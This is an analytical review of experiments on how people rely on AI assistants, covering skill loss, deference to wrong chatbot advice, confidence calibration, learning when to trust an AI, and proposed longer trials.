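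AI might even help beginners acquire the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than doctors who had trained without it. The study had only six doctors and did not assign them to groups at random, so the difference could easily come from the individuals.

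### A trial that would tell the explanations apart

The easiest useful next step would be to repeat Liu and colleagues' experiments and test people again the next day. If the gap between the AI users and the controls had disappeared, the cause was a temporary slump. If it remained, the controls had probably learned something that the AI users hadn't.

Fan proposes a more ambitious programme for students. Researchers would test them before they use AI, soon after, and again after a delay, and would include unfamiliar problems to see whether the learning carries over. They would randomly assign students to AI that gives answers, gives hints, comments on their attempts or evaluates those attempts, and record which parts of the work students still did themselves. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would require far larger groups than Shen and Tamkin's,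 which had 26 people each. By the usual formula, reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 390 people per group, and 0.1 takes nearly 1,600, before allowing for dropouts.

This design would mainly show whether learners fail to gain skills. Testing whether people lose skills requires a trial with people who are already competent, such as working programmers, and it should last for months because established skills fade slowly. Researchers would randomly assign some participants to use AI for one kind of task and others to keep doing it without AI. Everyone would take the same unaided tests at the start, on the day the AI is withdrawn, a week later and a few months later.

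The trial should also have a third group that stops doing the task altogether, which none of the experiments described here had. If the AI users declined no more than this group, the harm would come from lack of practice, and occasional work without AI should prevent it. If they declined more, AI use would be causing further harm, perhaps by making people give up sooner, and practice alone might not be enough.

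## Do people know when an AI-assisted answer is right?

Most people who use an AI still have it in front of them when they decide what to believe. At that moment, their ability to spot its mistakes matters more than how well they would do alone. To test this ability, experimenters give people questions, let them consult an AI that is sometimes wrong, and record their answers and how sure they are. People often follow wrong advice. They also feel surer of their answers with an AI, but whether they become overconfident depends on how often the AI is right, and in several of the best-known experiments the researchers set that rate themselves.

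### Following wrong advice

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add a System 3, which is reasoning that an AI does outside the brain, and call the resulting framework Tri-System Theory. Someone can use System 3 to support her own thinking, for instance by asking for a suggestion and examining it. Or she can adopt the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". They reserve the term "cognitive offloading" for the first case, although it usually covers both.

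They tested the theory on 1,372 people with seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was instructed to answer correctly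 and 32% right when it was instructed to answer incorrectly.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people are drawn to anyway, and those working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, so many people who "followed" a wrong answer would probably have given it without any help. A better measure is the fall in accuracy, from 46% to 32%. That average includes questions on which people never opened the chat. If wrong advice had an effect only when people saw it, it lowered their accuracy in those cases by about 27 percentage points.

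"Surrender" also describes a state of mind, but the experiments recorded only answers. Across all three experiments, when people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. People rejected the advice in the other cases, and got the question right in 20% of the total and wrong in 7%. The surrender count would include someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed.

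Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better-informed system can be the best policy. In their first experiment, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time still answered about 51% of questions correctly, five percentage points more than people without it, because they gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

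### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit cut accuracy on a question without AI from 47% to 33%. People under time pressure consulted the chatbot no more often than the others and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% of the time, compared with 75%), although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. When they rejected a wrong answer, they were less likely than the others to find the right one, and usually failed to. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure got 71% right when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

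In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious. Their accuracy improved everywhere:

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Average with AI |
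|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

The biggest improvement came on the question people answered without AI. As a result, the paid group did 19 points worse with wrong advice than when working alone, while the unpaid group did only 12 points worse. Payment and feedback made people think harder, but wrong advice still kept them from doing nearly as well as they could alone. Each person answered only one question without AI, so the scores for working alone are rough estimates. The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, because the same people received both.

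### Giving up on "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people would admit to not knowing, which Shaw and Nave did not. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked about six small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any question. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent an answer, and it was wrong almost every time.

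In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI. Across all the groups that weren't paid for accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as a search summary does, and the group not paid for accuracy declined to answer 1% of the time.

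The fall in accuracy is the most worrying of these results. People lost two-thirds of their right answers, so they must often have given up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for one the AI made up. If they had turned to the AI only when they had no idea, they would have replaced blanks with wrong answers and kept the answers they knew.

Paying people for right answers helped only a little. In three of the experiments, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. With these incentives, people who had AI asked for its advice somewhat less, and their accuracy rose by five to seven percentage points. In the experiment that reminded people of the payment rule at every question, those with AI declined only 8% of the questions and got 16% right. At those rates, someone would lose about 36 cents over the six questions.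 Someone without AI, declining 41% and getting 27% right, would lose about 3 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having a fluent answer available lowers people's threshold for answering, so that they reply when they would otherwise have held back. A simpler explanation, based on participants' confidence ratings, is that the AI may have made people far too sure without changing their threshold. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure. People with AI rated their confidence at 74 on average, so answering nearly everything made sense given how sure they were. People without AI averaged 38 and declined only 21% of the time, which suggests that they often answered when they should have declined. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing how sure people are, with and without AI, at the point where they stop answering.

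### What tests built on wrong advice can show

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their AI would get wrong, so they measured how far people defer to an AI, not how much it harms them overall. If they had chosen only questions that the AI gets right, they would have found that access to it raises accuracy enormously, and they would have learned just as little about the net effect. A better model would have changed the result even on the questions they used. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest one but often got the others right.

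Marcoccia and colleagues had a good reason to use an AI that was usually wrong. When an AI is usually right, following it is sensible, and nobody can tell careless deference from reasonable trust. They argue that because their AI was usually wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation. That conclusion is too strong, because whether trust is sensible depends on what people could have known when they gave it. Participants weren't told which model they were using or that the questions had been chosen to make it fail. Someone who has found chatbots reliable about films would reasonably expect this one to get the colour of a football shirt right.

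The experiments show that people had little protection when their expectations were wrong. Either the answers contained no signs of the problem, or few people acted on the signs.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones, is a better guide than average confidence to whether people would notice an error. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, measured it on 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. In their second study, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone. The AI group averaged 86% confidence on their right answers and 83% on their wrong ones, compared with 78% and 73% for those working alone. Both groups distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC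 of 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without, where 0.5 is chance.

Steyvers and colleagues found much the same when people judged a model's answers instead of their own. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal confidence in the same answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so it contained information about which answers were doubtful that did not reach readers.

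Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a user rechecks the 20% of its answers she trusts least. Rechecking a random 20% would find 20% of the errors. With an AUROC of 0.62 she would find about a third of them, and with 0.78 a little over half. These estimates assume that her levels of doubt follow one bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong answers.

Users' own corrections did not help in either set of experiments. ChatGPT alone solved an average of 13.65 of the 20 logic problems, slightly more than the people using it, who averaged 13.0 in the first study and 13.3 in the second. Steyvers and colleagues' participants accepted the model's answer to multiple-choice questions 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People who favor deferring to AI could fairly cite this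 as evidence that these participants should have overruled it less. The multiple-choice result is weak evidence about experts, since the questions came from specialist subjects that most participants had never studied.

Many users made little attempt to check. In the first of Fernandes and colleagues' studies, 59% said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the problem and taking the answer. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account of the research by the Finnish computing institute HIIT, most people rarely sent more than one message per problem.

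Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length and wording of the answers. Some participants saw a long explanation, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others saw a short one, or just a line such as "I am sure the answer is [B]." Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling whether it was. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare line, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People trusted answers much less when they began "I am not sure."

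That sensitivity is useful only if the wording matches the model's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at ratings where the two matched, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. When the stated confidence is wrong, few people notice. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people who worked with an overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. The rate of misuse, or over-reliance, was 41% among everyone who worked with that AI, compared with 28% among people whose AI reported its confidence accurately.

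### Are people more overconfident with AI than without it?

Fernandes and colleagues found that people overestimated their test scores about as much without AI as with it, though their studies are often cited as evidence that AI makes people overconfident. In the first study, 246 people who used ChatGPT solved 13.0 problems on average, about three and a half more than a large earlier sample who had worked without AI, but they thought they had solved 16.5. The second study had its own group working without AI and promised everyone a bonus for judging their score accurately. People with AI overestimated by 3.8 problems and people without it by 3.9.

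ChatGPT therefore raised people's estimates by about as much as it raised their scores. It did not make them more overconfident, though it failed to make them any less so. The same comparison is possible for the other experiments that had an unaided group. The last two columns of this table give the number of percentage points by which people's confidence, or their estimate of their own score, exceeded their accuracy:

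| Experiment | How often the AI was right | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, third experiment, unpaid | Almost never | 2 | 66 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half the time | 20 | 26 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | About half the time | 25 | 26 |
| Fernandes and colleagues, second study | 68% of the time | 20 | 19 |

The more often the AI was right, the less it added to overconfidence. The tasks and confidence questions differ too much between rows to establish a precise trend, but the comparison within each row is sound. People seem to start with a high opinion of AI and keep it however the AI performs. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not detectably less confident at the end. If confidence hardly changes, overconfidence depends mostly on how accurate the experimenter's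 AI is.

Other experiments have found underconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53, but the differences between the experiment's five groups could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not differ detectably in discrimination.

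In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) had people make diagnostic decisions alone or with different amounts of support. Confidence matched accuracy best among those working alone. People who handed over only the judgement became overconfident, while those who also handed over the work of remembering the information became underconfident. One possible reason is that people who still hold the facts in mind feel they have done the reasoning themselves, whereas people who have handed over everything have little to base any confidence on. The experiment is the best evidence that AI support can make calibration worse than it is without help. It also counts against the idea that the harm is always overconfidence.

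Some studies can't answer the question because everyone in them used AI. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three versions designed to make students think. Among the 85 participants, those with the standard chatbot learned the least but still felt they understood a lot. Students with a textbook might have felt the same. Steyvers and colleagues had no unaided group either, and they chose questions on which the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, less often than people had reason to expect.

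### What people are overconfident about

People who overestimate their scores by the same amount may be making different mistakes. After the first of Fernandes and colleagues' studies, participants who had used ChatGPT guessed that it would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems on its own, about four more than it did. That error is large enough to explain why they overestimated their joint score, whereas people who worked alone could only have been overrating themselves.

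Participants also guessed how many problems they could have solved without AI. Their average guess was 11.6 both before they started and after they had spent about 40 minutes working on twenty problems with ChatGPT. This was probably too high, since the earlier sample had averaged 9.5. But participants did not mistake the AI's ability for their own, at least in a set-up where they had to consult the chatbot about every problem and were therefore unlikely to forget its help.

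People may judge their own performance less accurately when help is less obvious. *Harder Than You Think*, a set of eight experiments with 2,440 people on outside assistance in general, found that people judged their performance more accurately when help came after a delay or when they had to choose it. AI summaries above search results appear immediately, without the user asking for them. Koch also describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements rose and fell with the confidence an AI expressed, and remained high after a confident AI was gone.

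AI also changed who was overconfident. Without it, the people with the lowest scores overestimated themselves by far the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, the pattern was much weaker because scores clustered around the chatbot's own score and nearly everyone overestimated theirs. Koch takes this as evidence against the popular claim that AI simply exaggerates the effect.

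HIIT drew more attention to another finding, that people who knew more about AI were more overconfident. The correlation was only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in overconfidence. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so people who tend to overrate themselves would score high on both measures.

### A fairer test

A fair test of whether AI leaves people overconfident would use a realistic mix of right and wrong answers. Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows how much the mix matters. Their participants got 31.5% right when the chatbot was wrong and 71% when it was right, so if it were right on a share *q* of the questions, their accuracy would be 31.5 + 39.5*q* percent. Assume that they would behave the same way whatever *q* was, and that their confidence would stay at 77%:

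| Chatbot right | Accuracy with AI | Overconfidence with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 32% | 46 points |
| 50% of the time | 51% | 26 points |
| 66% of the time | 58% | 19 points |
| 95% of the time | 69% | 8 points |

People working alone got 46% right and were about 20 points overconfident. On these assumptions, the chatbot would improve accuracy if it were right more than 36% of the time, and reduce overconfidence if it were right more than about two-thirds of the time. Studies could therefore find that AI increases or reduces overconfidence depending on the chatbot's accuracy, even if users behaved the same way.

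How carefully people check AI answers may depend on how often those answers are wrong. Someone who catches a chatbot in two mistakes may start checking everything, while someone who has seen 50 good answers in a row may stop reading closely. If so, experiments in which half the answers are wrong would underestimate how often people miss an error in ordinary use. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same few wrong answers, mixed with many right answers for one group and many other wrong answers for the other, and comparing how often each group catches the shared errors.

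The errors should also be ones the AI really makes. Shaw and Nave planted mistakes that people are tempted to make themselves, which are probably harder to catch than random slips. Marcoccia and colleagues used the AI's own fabrications, but these concerned details few people could have known. A better test would take questions people ask chatbots in daily life, have a current model answer them, and mark the answers afterwards. An unaided group should answer the same questions, and everyone should rate each answer and their own ability separately.

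Studies should also let participants check answers elsewhere. Steyvers and colleagues told people not to look up the short-answer questions, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids. These rules make an experiment easier to control, but they rule out what people would most often do at home to catch a wrong answer. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere.

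A realistic version of such a test would need a lot of data. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 500 people answering 20 questions each would see about 500 wrong answers, an average of one per person. One error is too few to measure how well someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Designing Against Deskilling* had a similar problem because 64 of the 146 people in its group without AI got every question right or every question wrong, which left them with no usable score. Researchers would have to pool answers across many people or follow each person long enough to collect more errors.

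## Does calibration improve with experience?

An experiment that lasts under an hour gives people little chance to learn an AI's weaknesses. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day may learn, for example, that it explains tax rules well but gets train times wrong, and start checking only the train times. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes how users form a picture of an AI's competence in this way over many interactions. If ordinary users came close to knowing exactly which answers to accept, the overconfidence that researchers find within a single session would be temporary.

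### What users need in order to learn

A user can learn where an AI fails only if she discovers its errors soon enough to connect them with the answers she got, and only if it keeps failing on the same kinds of questions. Weather forecasters are well placed to learn because they find out the next day whether it rained. So are programmers who ask an AI for code, since faulty code often won't run.

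Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that many other users are worse off. People mostly ask AI about things they don't already know, so mistakes are hard for them to notice. Bad advice about savings or diet may take years to do visible harm. An applicant who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the chatbot's advice was to blame. Some historical and political questions never get a definite answer, and a response that leaves something out may never look wrong.

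*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites evidence that people who get little feedback form opinions about an AI using rules of thumb, which can produce both over-reliance and under-reliance. One such rule, which Jones and colleagues take from research on human advisers, is to trust an adviser who confidently agrees with you, but this works only if you were already right.

### Five conversations with an adviser

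Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn how far to trust an AI. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth. Each question had two possible answers, and in the first experiment people got 49% right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

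In the first four conversations, the model built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did not. Both experiments ended with a question that the participant had been unsure about. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and set a harder test. It ended with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of people who adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation:

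| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of own answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure of own answer, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure of own answer, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people followed a reliable model much more than an unreliable one. Without feedback, the model's reliability made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Participants were not paid for accuracy, so feedback alone can evidently change how much people trust an AI. Shaw and Nave's experiment left open whether it could.

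The 67% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because everyone who followed the model on that last question gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Feedback had correctly taught them that the model was reliable, which made them more likely than people without feedback to accept its first mistake. Trusting the model was still reasonable, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong, and the model had answered all four earlier questions correctly.

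Following a model after seeing it fail four times is harder to defend. An adviser that picked answers at random would have only a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong four times in a row. Participants in the first experiment rated this model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its last answer, partly because they were so unsure of their own. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people would have switched by chance.

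Spotting individual errors did not make people warier of the model either. In the third experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the model in the early conversations switched to 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet on the last question, people who had heard only false answers were as easy to persuade as people who had heard only true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

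### Prior confidence and human advisers

People who already know the answer have some protection against false arguments. Combining the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that someone who was right and 50% confident would give way to the model's false argument 82% of the time, compared with 60% at 90% confidence. Confidence mattered less among people who started out wrong. The model's true argument persuaded 83% of them at 50% confidence and 77% at 90%. So for people who were unsure, who are also the most likely to ask an AI, true arguments were barely more persuasive than false ones. People who called themselves knowledgeable about the subject were no better at resisting false arguments, but people who enjoyed effortful thinking were.

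In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 or other participants, with feedback throughout. They ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. The gap was already present in first conversations, where the AI's position prevailed in 83% of disagreements and the human's in 50%.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is "lost rather than gained". The high starting point is well supported. It is less certain that trust isn't gained, because the AI's early advice was true more often than its later advice, which hides any growth in trust. In a comparison that removed this imbalance, four correct answers raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%. A good record probably increases people's trust, but there isn't much room for it to grow.

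The comparison with human advisers is better evidence about the effect of arguments than about trust in machines. Participants were not told whether their adviser was a person. Those with a human adviser guessed "AI" about half the time, and their guess had no detectable effect on whether they were persuaded. The AI's messages were about four times as long as those of the human advisers, who often argued badly even for correct answers. One explained that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". This difference in arguments may also be why a perfect record had no detectable effect on the human advisers' influence, while the AI won 90% of final disagreements after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one.

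These experiments tested whether people can learn that an AI is generally good or generally bad. The hopeful argument is that people can learn *where* it fails, which would be more useful. The experiments could not test this, because a model that is always wrong has no subjects it handles well, and the mixed model's errors followed no pattern that a participant could have discovered.

### Learning which answers to trust

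An older experiment by Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, came closer to testing that. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and immediately found out whether they had won.

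The simulated AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was usually higher when it was right. People in the control group soon learned to use its confidence to judge its answers, in sessions that averaged 6.7 minutes. They bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly. The best possible strategy would have scored about 91%, given how the researchers generated the confidence percentages. So with an informative signal and instant feedback, people can learn to tell good answers from bad ones almost as well as the signal allows.

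Another group saw the same kind of answers, except that the eleventh to fifteenth were all wrong and were shown with 70% to 100% confidence. Afterwards, this group bet 5 cents on average and judged only 78% of answers correctly. Their bets stayed low even though the remaining 45 answers were as trustworthy as the control group's. They also earned less, about 4.0 cents per answer compared with 5.2.

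Dhuliawala and colleagues describe this as damaged trust that recovers very slowly, though "slowly" here means over a few minutes. Participants couldn't know that the confident errors had stopped, so their caution was reasonable. A follow-up experiment also suggests that people get better again at telling right answers from wrong ones before they are willing to bet more on them. After nine confident errors, participants judged 72% of answers correctly at first and 84% later on, while their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents.

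This seems to contradict Jones and colleagues, whose participants kept following an AI after four errors in a row, but the two groups had different evidence. The bettors had only a percentage, so once it had misled them, they had no other reason to believe the answer. Jones and colleagues' participants were given a fluent argument each time, except for some in the third experiment who saw only a hint, such as "The correct answer is: A". After four wrong hints, just 6% of them followed the fifth.

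### What people learn about themselves

Experience with an AI can also change how people judge their own abilities. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 Americans used eight facts about a person, including age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI that showed its own prediction and confidence, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80%.

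People's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's. Those who had been less sure than the AI tended to become surer, and some who had been more sure became less so. Their accuracy stayed the same, averaging 64%, so anyone who ended up at the AI's level of confidence was about 16 points overconfident. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so any further move towards its confidence level made their calibration worse. A less confident AI might have improved their calibration.

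The shift weakened but persisted after the AI was removed. Feedback helped here too. Among people told after each prediction whether they were right, confidence in the last round was no longer detectably closer to the AI's than at the start.

Li and colleagues also found that more accurate people were slightly more confident in the first round, with a correlation of 0.17, and that this link was gone by the second. A correlation that small accounts for only 3% of the differences between people, so its disappearance was a small change. The larger weakness is that nobody made all 120 predictions without AI, so some people may have grown more confident from practice. The whole experiment also took about half an hour, which means it tested people a few minutes after the AI was removed.

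In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied people's beliefs about how much time AI saves them, which users might expect to judge accurately with experience. The tasks were simple, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. One group predicted that using a chatbot would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task. When another group did the tasks, the chatbot saved 7.5 seconds, a saving small enough that it could be due to chance. On the easiest tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with the chatbot, largely because they had to write a prompt.

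In a further experiment with 592 people, some did two tasks with the chatbot, some did two tasks alone and some did neither. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that the tasks were faster to do alone, although people who chose the chatbot took about seven seconds longer.

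The change in belief was small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and most people still recognised that the easy tasks were quicker without AI. Habit might explain the extra use just as well as a mistaken belief. Still, people's estimates got worse after two tasks with the chatbot, even though they had experienced how long it took. Using a chatbot doesn't show people how long the same task would have taken without it. To find that out, they would have to do similar tasks both ways and time themselves.

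### Four weeks of judging the news

Few studies have followed the same people for longer than a day. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain for four weeks. At the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Then they judged new items alone.

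The chatbot raised accuracy by 22.4 percentage points in the first session, 15.3 in the second and 26.1 in the third. Unaided accuracy did not improve. The table shows how scores changed between the first session and the last:

| | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Alone, before using the chatbot | −6.8 points (could be chance) |
| With the chatbot | About −3 points |
| Alone, just after using the chatbot | −15.3 points |

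The 15-point fall has attracted the most attention. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes it as a decline "compared to before the study started". The figure compares the end of the last session with the end of the first, and people had just used the chatbot at both points. Their performance at the start of each session, before they had any help, is a fairer measure of lasting skill. That fell by less than half as much, and the true change could plausibly be anything from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain.

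Nearly all of the larger fall came from people taking fake items to be real. This is consistent with their becoming less watchful right after getting help, but they may also have been bored by the third session. Rani and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart because they had no group that judged the news without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that one would have helped. Of the 105 people who signed up, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks.

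The study provides little evidence about whether people learn when to distrust an AI, because the researchers removed the six news items that the chatbot misjudged before participants used it, leaving them no reason to distrust it. It does offer a hint about how well people judge their own improvement. Eighteen participants began as sceptics and came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes, while the average score across all 67 participants was falling. However, these 18 may have done better than the rest.

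### When errors become rare

Users of a more accurate AI have fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a user has to find out the truth about 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she needs 299. If she asks five questions a day and finds out the truth about one answer in ten, reaching 29 would take about two months and reaching 299 would take about 20 months. Even then, she could learn little from a single error about which subjects to be careful with.

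Rare errors may also be harder to notice. Psychologists have found that people searching for something uncommon, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, miss it more often than they would if it were common, which they call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the effect among people who labelled images. In one of its studies, where only 10% of the images were positive cases, people missed them so often that pooling several people's judgements raised the miss rate. The effect may not apply to checking a chatbot's answers, which is a different task from scanning images.

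Some errors also reduce people's trust more than others. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier experiments in which people judged a system less accurate when it failed at something easy than when it failed at something hard. If that holds for chatbots, one that fails only on hard questions will keep more of its users' trust than an equally inaccurate one that sometimes fails at easy tasks, such as counting the letters in a word.

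This doesn't make a more accurate AI worse for its users. If an AI is right 99% of the time, accepting all its answers is good enough for most purposes. But its users won't learn to spot the 1% that are wrong, which matters if one of them is about the dose of a drug.

### When the system changes

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* argues that AI updates should stay compatible with what users have come to expect, because updates can make users' experience out of date. In a made-up example, an AI gets 48 of 50 tax questions and 30 of 50 travel questions right. Its user, who can answer 40 of the travel questions correctly herself, has learned to follow it only on tax, so she gets 88 out of 100. An update then changes the AI's scores to 42 on tax and 49 on travel. The AI's total rises from 78 to 91, but if she still follows it only on tax, her own score drops to 82.

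She would do better to start following the AI on travel too, but she has no way of knowing that. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and a finding that merely telling people a model has changed can help repair their trust after failures. From such a notice, the user in the example would learn that her experience may be out of date, but not that she should worry about tax. Repairing trust is an improvement only if the new model is reliable enough to justify it.

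Frequent model updates make it even harder to learn from rare errors. The user who needs 20 months to encounter one error would go through three models in that time if the developer released a new one every six months. Some of what she had learned might still apply, since a new model can share the old one's weaknesses, but she would have to find out which parts by waiting for more errors.

### A trial that lasts a year

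The available studies cover very little experience with AI. In the experiments by Jones, Li, Yu and Dhuliawala and their respective colleagues, each participant took part in a single session. Rani and colleagues' study lasted four weeks. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) questioned students and staff at a German university institute in three rounds over about six months.

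That last study is too weak to settle much. Each round had between 21 and 36 participants, and some joined or left during the study. By the third round, nearly all used AI every day. On the hardest of four maths problems, 48% got the right answer, and belief that the answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher. But Hümmer and colleagues asked only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem whether they thought its solution was correct, so the two figures may not cover the same people. They had no control group and ran no statistical tests, and they present the study as a pilot.

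*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure reliance and trust immediately after people have used an AI. It describes a few studies of repeated use. In one, chess players who received plentiful feedback from an AI either improved or stagnated, depending on how they chose to engage with it. In another, logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its imperfections. These studies examined whether people relied on AI appropriately, but not whether they could still reason as well without it.

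A year-long trial could compare four groups of people who already use chatbots. Two groups would use the same model all year, and two would get a new model after six months without being told, as often happens now. Within each pair, one group would have only the feedback that daily life provides. Human checkers would also tell the other group, within a day or so, whether a random sample of the answers it had received were correct. The researchers would need a developer's help to keep an old model running.

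Every three months, everyone would take a test with no feedback:

- They would estimate how many answers in 100 their chatbot gets right in each of several subjects. The researchers would compare these estimates with its true scores.
- They would rate how likely each of 40 new answers from the chatbot was to be correct. Eight of the answers would contain errors that it had really made, to give each person enough errors to judge.
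- They would answer other questions alone and say how sure they were, to show whether their confidence in themselves had drifted towards the AI's.

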